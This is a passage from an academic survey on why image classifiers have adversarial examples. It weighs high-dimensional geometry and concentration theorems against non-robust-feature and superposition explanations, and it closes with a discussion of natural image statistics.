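where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the limit is 0.10.

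The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size has the least area within a given distance of it. On a sphere, this shape is a round cap. Each coordinate of a random point on a 500-dimensional unit sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore starts only 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator. Nearly the whole sphere lies within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator, so most points are close to the cap. On average, they would be even closer to an error set of the same size and any other shape.

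Under this limit, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 for the distance to double from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. At every error rate they could measure, the distances were close to the limit. These networks were about as robust as any classifier with the same error rate could be, so no special flaw in the networks is needed to explain their nearby errors on this task.

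The spheres are a poor model of photographs in one important respect, their codimension. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so its codimension is 1, whereas the off-manifold view concerns data whose intrinsic dimension k is far below n. For an attack that stays on the surface, the formula uses the dimension of the surface. If images filled a sphere with as many dimensions as a 224 by 224 photograph has pixel values, a 1% error rate would put an error within 0.6% of the radius. If they filled a 50-dimensional sphere, the limit would be about 33% of the radius, which is not a small change. The argument therefore works only if natural images vary in a very large number of independent ways.

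The spheres also have no counterpart to an imperceptible change. A distance of 0.18 is small compared with the distance between random points, but it is 18% of the point's own length and more than half of the gap between the spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry rather than a proof about real images, partly because human perception does not follow a norm exactly. Gilmer and colleagues were also cautious about extending the result to photographs. They offered the spheres as a counterexample to several existing explanations, and the experiment serves that purpose because it proves that a network can have adversarial examples that stay on the manifold.

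### Errors under random noise

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use a known distribution instead, the noisy copies of a single image. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and measure μ, the share of copies that the classifier mislabels.

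Suppose the decision boundary near the image is flat and lies at a distance d. Noise carries the image across only through its component at right angles to the boundary, and this component has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The share of errors is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and so

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy copies are errors, the distance d to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the dimension n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with it. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than d. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, about 24 times d. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by about one brightness step. A classifier that is right 99% of the time under plainly visible noise can therefore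 still make an error after a change too small for anyone to notice.

Ford and colleagues apply Tanay and Griffin's account of random noise in reverse, using the small amount of harm that noise does to predict how close the nearest error is.

Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found by an attack. In the two slices they highlight, both errors lay in the same connected region, whose edge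 was nearly straight. This does not fit the isolated "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

The fit is looser for some images. With σ at 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest image with that label would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary were flat there too, 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Unless the network did mislabel that many, its boundary must curve sharply near the photograph.

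Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to cover boundaries of any shape. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is below one half. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and it reaches this limit when the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. The five networks they measured were close to the limit.

However, the theorem concerns the noisy copies, not the clean image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ at 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, the length of the noise hardly varies, and about 1% of the copies land beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Ford and colleagues measured trained networks and found errors close to clean images as well. This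 finding has at least one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that gained robustness to small perturbations without getting any better at classifying noisy digits.

A more basic objection is that noisy images are themselves off the manifold. Noise of length 5.54 takes a photograph much farther from natural images than an attack does. The errors that Ford and colleagues start from are therefore on off-manifold images, so a supporter of the off-manifold view can accept their whole analysis. Ford and colleagues would reply that this hardly matters. People recognise noisy pictures easily, so failing on them is an ordinary shortcoming, and once a classifier has it, nearby errors need no further explanation. This reply usefully changes the question from why errors are so close to why a classifier makes errors in noise at all. But it does not show that the errors lie on the manifold,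 as the errors on the spheres do.

Training on noisy images made CIFAR-10 networks moderately more robust to attacks, and adversarial training reduced errors in noise. Both views predict these results, so the training experiments do not distinguish between them either. Noise training also leaves many errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken. None had improved accuracy in noise, so a simple noise test would have shown that they were weak.

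### Theorems that hold for any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generative model g makes natural images from a latent vector z, a list of k independent, normally distributed numbers. They also assume that g is smooth, so that a small change in z makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, the image never changes by more than L times the change in z. If no label covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length ε or less is at least

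1 − √(π/2) · e^(−ε²/2L²).

When ε is 2L, this share is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of z, about √k, a perturbation of size 2L is 2L/√k of the average image length. For L = 1, this is 20% when k is 100 and 2% when k is 10,000. The perturbed image is also an output of g, so the attacker does not have to leave the manifold.

A similar argument covers transfer between networks. If two networks disagree on a fraction δ of images, the share of images guaranteed to have a single perturbation within the same length that changes both answers is 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one network. With 2% disagreement and a length of 2L, at least 79% of images have such a perturbation. The theorem guarantees only that the perturbation exists, and an attacker who can see just one of the networks may not find it.

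Fawzi and colleagues also proved that leaving the manifold need not help an attacker much. Any classifier can be given an extra step that replaces each input with the nearest image that g can produce. If an attacker moves an image by a distance r, the replacement is at most r from the altered image, and so at most 2r from the original. To change the label, r must therefore be at least half the distance from the original to the nearest on-manifold image with a different label. Ordinary networks lack this step, and the table shows how much difference that makes. It gives the perturbation length, as a percentage of the length of the image, that is enough to change the label for a quarter of images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the generator had a latent dimension of 100 for both sets.

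| Data and network | Theoretical limit | On-manifold | Unrestricted | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 36 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10 | 0.48 | 0.023 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10 | 0.59 | 0.020 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 4.2 |

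Every network is far below the limit. The ordinary Wide ResNet is below it by a factor of 500, so the theorem explains very little of that network's weakness. The last column favours the off-manifold view for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made the unrestricted distance ten times longer but the on-manifold distance only 1.4 times longer, as expected if its main effect were to correct the classifier's behaviour off the manifold. However, the accuracy of the on-manifold distances depends on the quality of the generator's images, and the generator was fairly crude by present standards.

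The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier, so it also applies to a person sorting the same images. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. Either the latent dimension k is fairly small, or the generator is discontinuous, for instance because each class has its own generator. A latent dimension of 100 is compatible with human robustness, because the limits in the table are large. The inference from human vision needs some care, because the theorem limits the length of a perturbation rather than how visible it is.

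Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replace the generator with an assumption about density. Images are points in the cube where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and the density of each class never exceeds some number U, where a uniform spread over the cube has U = 1. Consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, a random image of that class is either already misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

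1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a uniform spread, this is over 99% at ε = 1, a small distance compared with the CIFAR-10 cube's diagonal of 55. But the guarantee weakens as U grows. If each pixel value of a class varied independently over half of its range, which is far more variety than real images have, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, nearly half the diagonal. If the images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing at any ε.

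Shafahi and colleagues anticipate this and suggest adding a little random noise to every image, which gives the data a finite density. The theorem then applies to the noisy images, with the same drawback as in the analysis of Ford and colleagues. It also remains weak, because with noise of at most 8/255 per value, U can still be as large as about 16ⁿ. The result is weak for the L-infinity norm too, and they show that on the cube a better proof could not fully remove this weakness.

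These theorems rest on different definitions of an adversarial example. On the two spheres, an altered point keeps its true class, so a changed label is always a mistake. Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. count any change of label, even one by a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier changes its label only when the image's true class has changed, so for such a classifier their theorems show that the classes lie close together. An attack that turns a cat into something people also call a dog is not what researchers set out to explain.

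### Whether the limits matter for real images

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible robustness, relative to the image's length as a vector, is the same at every size. Yet ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew, while adversarially trained ones scaled roughly as the theorem predicts. Since the enlarged digits contain no new information, the extra weakness must come from training. Enlarging adds only directions in which the digits never vary, so this result fits the off-manifold view better than the view that high dimension causes nearby errors. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, were also far more vulnerable than those trained on digits enlarged to 3,136. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the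 greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

A more direct test is to find which set containing, say, 1% of all images grows least when enlarged to include every image within the perturbation budget. If even that set grows to cover most images, then any classifier with a 1% error rate is vulnerable. If it hardly grows, ordinary error does not force errors to be nearby.

Gilmer and colleagues found a set of this kind for MNIST. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and cut off the 1% at one end. The average L2 distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than they needed to be. When Gilmer and colleagues instead cut across a direction of low variance, the set contained only 0.01% of digits but was on average 0.084 away. The distance to the errors therefore depends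 much more on the direction of the boundary than on the error rate, as Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries would lead us to expect.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the search into a general method and proved that its estimate approaches the true limit as the data and the complexity of the sets grow. For CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 5.9% of the images that grew to 18.1% when expanded by 8/255. Another set, chosen to be closer to the error rate of an adversarially trained network of the time, grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. That network was wrong on 12.7% of unaltered images and 53.0% under attack, so a large gap remained. On MNIST the gap was small, with the expanded set at 8.3% and the network's error under attack at 10.7%, which suggested that the network there was close to the limit.

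Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) overturned that suggestion in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched among sets on one side of a flat boundary and found some that grew much less. On MNIST at the same budget of 0.3, a set of 1.25% grew only to 1.75%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a set of 5.2% grew to 6.3%. A classifier with about 5% error could therefore in principle have a robust accuracy of almost 94%, while the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that this kind of geometry is not the main cause of vulnerability on these image sets. Their results show that error in high dimensions does not make nearby errors unavoidable for these images. They built their sets without a learning algorithm, though, so nobody knows whether training could produce a classifier with errors placed this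 way.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, extended the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues to image generators that take the class as an input. They again found a large gap between the theoretical limits on robustness and the robustness of the best models.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the fair objection that the searches for error sets ignore labels. An error set can be any 5% of the images, including images that no reasonable classifier would get wrong. Real networks make most of their errors on images whose labels are uncertain, and restricting the search to regions of such images gives more accurate limits.

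Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which distributions allow a robust classifier, since human vision appears to be robust. They proved that such a classifier can exist only if a class concentrates nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured photographs at a range of resolutions and found that real classes do concentrate at an exponential rate, contrary to what most of the impossibility theorems assume. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it does not prove that a robust classifier exists. The study also found that attacks were easier at higher resolutions, as those theorems predict. Because the theorems' main assumption fails for these photographs, something other than the geometry in those theorems must produce at least part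 of the effect.

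## The view that perturbations exploit signals and structure the network really uses

Real networks are far less robust than high dimension allows, so something about the networks or their training data must account for the rest of their vulnerability. Another group of explanations holds that an attacker changes the same quantities that the network has learned to rely on when labeling ordinary photographs, so the wrong answer follows from the way the network normally works.

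### Many small changes that add up

The oldest explanation of this kind is the linear one of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε does the most damage to a linear classifier by shifting every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. If the signs are random instead, the score typically changes by only εm√n, assuming the weights are of similar size. That is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the aligned perturbation changes the score by 5.9 and the random one by about 0.015.

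Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their fast gradient sign method therefore treats the network as linear around the image and sets

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst perturbation. With ε at 0.25, it raised the error rate of one that tells handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1, and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The success of one straight step was their main evidence that linearity is to blame. The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy digits helped so little. Random noise has an average effect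 of zero on any weighted sum, so noisy digits are often no harder to classify than clean ones.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows in proportion to n, so the effect of the perturbation relative to the score stays the same. They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine gave the left half weights near zero and the right half roughly equal weights. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and any further change produces a picture that people would also assign to the other class. The task has 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear, so linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

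In that task, the classes differ by the whole range from black to white. Tiny changes are dangerous only if the classifier relies on tiny differences, and the linear explanation does not predict when it will.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easily reversed

Suppose that every pixel value were, on average, one brightness step lighter in cat photographs and one step darker in dog photographs, and that each value otherwise varied independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody could see the difference. But averaging over 150,528 values reduces the standard deviation to 0.25/388, or 0.00064, while the shift remains 1/255, or 0.0039. A classifier that checked only the average brightness would mislabel fewer than one photograph in a billion. An attacker could reverse its answer by darkening every value of a cat photograph by two steps.

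Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image collections are full of such patterns and that ordinary training makes networks depend on them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

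E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over real images. It is robustly useful if

E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition even with γ = 0. In the invented example, average brightness has a ρ of about 0.99, and a perturbation of two steps per value changes this to about −0.99. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, because the loss on unaltered images does not depend on robustness.

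Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly dependent on each other, so real non-robust features would have to be finer patterns than overall brightness. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes these features as noise-like when isolated.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they recorded the values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen image until the network produced the same values, and gave the result the first image's label. The new images should contain little useful information except the features that the adversarially trained network uses. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy of newly trained networks on the original test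 images, with attacks limited by L2 length.

| Training images | Training method | Unaltered | Attack at 0.25 | Attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

How fragile a network is after ordinary training therefore depends on the data. This is also evidence against leftover starting weights being the main cause of fragility on CIFAR-10, unless the altered images happen to vary in more directions than the originals. But the robustness is limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and under attacks of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6%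 after adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

### Training on wrong labels

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears more directly on the off-manifold view. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

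When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network correctly labelled 63.3% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. A second experiment used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would then label clean cats as deer and score close to zero. The new networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on the animal classes.

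This should not have happened if the perturbations had merely pushed images to places where the first network's output was accidental. If the attacker had brightened the never-varying corner pixel whenever the target was "deer", the new network could have learned that a bright corner means "deer". But that corner looks the same in every clean image, so the rule would not have helped on the test, and the network would have had only the misleading shapes to go on. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real deer from other animals.

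This would also explain why perturbations transfer, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images perturbed to fool one network. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the first network's perturbations.

### Replies to the experiment

In August 2019 *Distill* published several comments on these experiments. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), showed that visible, robust features explain part of the result with random labels. The attack shifts every feature the network uses, including robust ones, slightly towards the target class. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to the images, so even a slight shift creates a correlation that a new network can learn. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images after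 training on the random-label set. After training on the fixed-rule set it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, until it labelled 63.1% of test images correctly, then used it to relabel the training set and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test images. Wallace concluded that a trained network's mistakes carry information about it that a new network can recover. Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the new network recovers the old one's features, but pointed out that this helps on clean images only if those features are useful there.

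Wallace also used a digit classifier to assign digit labels to pictures of clothes, then trained a new network on those pictures and labels. The new network labelled 91.04% of real digits correctly. Pictures of clothes lie far from the manifold of digits, so a network can learn about real images from examples well off their manifold. The success of the wrong-label experiment therefore doesn't prove that the perturbed images lie on the manifold.

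Shamir and colleagues use their dimpled boundary to explain the experiment without appealing to useful features. The first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the dog images. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and labels them "dog", and moves dogs up by 2ε and labels them "cat". The second network's boundary first aligns with the displaced images and then bends away from them by ε, which puts it ε above the displaced cats. This is almost where the first boundary was, so clean cats are again on the "cat" side. Shamir and colleagues support this explanation with a schematic drawing rather than a measurement, and the explanation depends on where the second boundary settles. A flat boundary at the height of the clean images would also separate the displaced ones perfectly, but the clean images would then lie on it.

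This reading also seems to predict that, in the wrong-label experiment, any adversarial examples would teach a network to classify clean images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that do not. He searched for perturbations that made one network give the target label while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, kept giving the correct one. At a perturbation size of 8/255, 98.6% of them succeeded against the chosen network, but only 0.8% fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. In the wrong-label experiment with the fixed rule, a network trained on his images scored 2.5% on clean images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary perturbations. The network trained on his images had learned the misleading shapes, and gave clean images the next class on the list 75.9% of the time.

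Nakkiran thinks of the gradient as the sum of an on-manifold part, which carries features of the target class, and a random off-manifold part, which his method is meant to isolate. His experiments tested transfer and learning, but not where the images lie relative to the manifold. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing the bugs would still leave networks vulnerable, because useful non-robust features would remain.

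How often ordinary attacks exploit bugs in a single network, rather than features that similar networks share, depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues measured how much a perturbation changes the average output of four other networks of the same design, relative to the difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug in one network, and a value near 1 indicates that the perturbation has changed features the networks share. Against ordinary networks, a large share of the successful attacks with very small budgets exploited bugs, while most attacks with larger budgets changed shared features. Perturbations that exploited bugs were also easier to undo. Random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes restored the correct label for 85.7% of perturbations built not to transfer, but for only 4.5% of ordinary ones at 16/255.

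Researchers still dispute whether non-robust features should be called useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises this question, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes the objection that these features help only when a network trains on labels, not under other training methods. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks. If that is correct, these features affect how networks label real photographs, sometimes helping and sometimes misleading them.

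### More features than dimensions

Non-robust features are patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look instead at how a network stores features internally. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, though, the layer can store many more than d by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. When the network reads out feature j, it gets

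aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It is usually small, because few features are active at once and their contributions partly cancel.

An attacker can keep these contributions from canceling. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each with a strength of 0.02. If the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 1, as much as a fully active feature. With random signs, they typically add up to about 0.03. This is the linear explanation applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

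Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability dipped, however, when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference in ordinary networks was about twice that in robust ones.

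Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's values as a small number of active features. These reconstructed the layers of robust ImageNet networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks. In the last stage of an ordinary network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the single-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of real networks' vulnerability it explains.

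Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this account to non-robust features. He gave the toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent the robust and non-robust kinds. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity he tried, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. However, the set-up makes this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones and he scaled the attack to the length of the whole input, making it more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take.

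Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues ran a sharper test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). They trained small networks to pass all the classes through a narrow layer and then pick the class with the most evidence. Because the networks were linear, they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions. The perturbations that attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had one dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

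They also changed how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. With strong correlations across all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. This similarity in arrangement gives a definite mechanism for transfer, which leftover starting weights cannot provide.

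Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network. They measured how far each attack pushed the image towards each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with what the overlaps between class directions would predict. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Yet networks with plenty of room for ten classes are also easy to fool. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the robustness of these transformers stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Overlap between class directions can therefore cause adversarial examples, but it is probably not the main cause in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Stevinson and colleagues likewise call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.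 Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but their main experiments did not measure this.

In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay should shrink weights left over from initialization but may increase interference. This could be one reason it has shown no clear benefit against attacks.

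### Whether these accounts exclude the off-manifold view

The linear explanation applies whether or not perturbed images leave the manifold, because a perturbation aligned with the weights changes the score by the same amount wherever the image lies. Non-robust features look harder to reconcile with the off-manifold view, because a feature is useful only if it differs between real images of different classes. A direction in which real images never vary therefore cannot be a useful feature by itself. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the off-manifold dimensions correspond to non-robust features, but this can be true only of an approximate manifold. Their autoencoder reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers, and the detail it discarded may well have included fine patterns that predict the class.

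Changing a useful feature can still take an image off the manifold, because real images may never contain the resulting combination of features. In the invented example, an attacker darkens a cat photograph by two steps per value, which gives it the average brightness of an ordinary dog photograph. But average brightness among cat photographs has a standard deviation of only 0.00064, and the attacker has moved it by 0.0078, or about 12 standard deviations. The image is now about 10³² times less probable as a picture of a cat, and it is no more plausible as a picture of a dog, because it still shows a cat. It is off-manifold in the sense of low density, yet the classifier mislabels it because of a feature learned from real photographs. Similarly, Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit interference between features in superposition to be off-manifold in general, because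 natural images do not activate features in the combinations that attackers use.

The wrong-label experiment therefore leaves open where perturbed images lie. But for much of what ordinary attacks do, it rules out the claim that training left the network's response to them undetermined. Wallace's pictures of clothes support this, because the digit classifier's outputs still reflected what it had learned about digits, even on images far from any digit.

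Some weaknesses do fit the stronger claim, and the formal definition of a non-robust feature includes them. For example, if a corner pixel is constant across real images, adding a large multiple of its departure from that constant to any robust feature leaves the feature unchanged on those images. The new feature is therefore useful, but an attacker can reverse it by changing that one pixel. Nakkiran objects that by this definition every distribution has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but note that these mixtures could not have produced the wrong-label result. The attack would have changed only the useless pixel term, and the new network would have learned to link the robust part with the wrong class.

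Even an adversarial example caused by a bug in the network need not lie off the manifold. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with pixel values of −1 and +1, random noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, and wrong labels on 10% of the training images. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its classification of almost every test image. These changes leave about 95% of the pixels within the range of the original noise, where every value is equally probable.

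## What is known about the distribution of natural images

Nakkiran generated his black and white squares from a rule he wrote, so anyone can check whether the rule could have produced a perturbed square. Nobody has such a rule for photographs, so judging whether a perturbed photograph has left the set of natural images requires some description of that set. Researchers have worked on one since the 1980s, at first to understand how animals see.

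Researchers do not agree on which images count as natural. *Recomposed realities* (2025), a work on animating still photographs, contrasts two definitions. The first covers any photograph of any scene taken with an ordinary camera. The second covers images whose statistics resemble those to which human vision has adapted. A close-up of a circuit board meets the first definition but may not meet the second, and the same may be true of some ImageNet images, since many show manufactured objects.

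### Regularities that photographs share

*Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) argues that natural scenes can be described in general terms despite their variety. Field analysed six scenes from England and Greece, chosen to exclude buildings, roads and other artificial objects. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and shade to fine stripes, and the power spectrum measures how much contrast each spatial frequency f contributes. Field found that power falls roughly as 1/f², so a pattern with twice the frequency has a quarter of the power.

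Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, considered invariance to scale perhaps the most notable property of these images, meaning that their statistics stay the same when one zooms in or out. A 1/f² spectrum behaves this way. The number of wave patterns with frequencies near f grows in proportion to f, so the total power between f and 2f is

∫ (1/f²) · 2πf df = 2π ln 2,

whatever f is. Zooming shifts power from one band of frequencies to the next, and every band holds the same amount.

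The spectrum identifies the directions in image space along which photographs vary little. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes repeat 112 times, so they have about 12,500 times less power than a pattern that spans the image once, and their standard deviation is 112 times smaller. Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt towards directions of this kind, but photographs still vary slightly along all of them. Images with the same spectrum but randomly placed waves look like clouds and vary in all n dimensions. The spectrum therefore doesn't determine whether natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

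Edges are part of what the clouds lack. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained an algorithm to write small patches of photographs as sums

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …,

where the φ's are patterns that the algorithm learns and the a's are their strengths in a given patch. Training favours patterns that reproduce the patches accurately while keeping most strengths near zero. The algorithm learned short, oriented strokes, each limited to one place and one range of scales, much like the stimuli to which certain cells in the visual cortex respond. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that principal components, which depend only on variances and correlations, do not give localised strokes for patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

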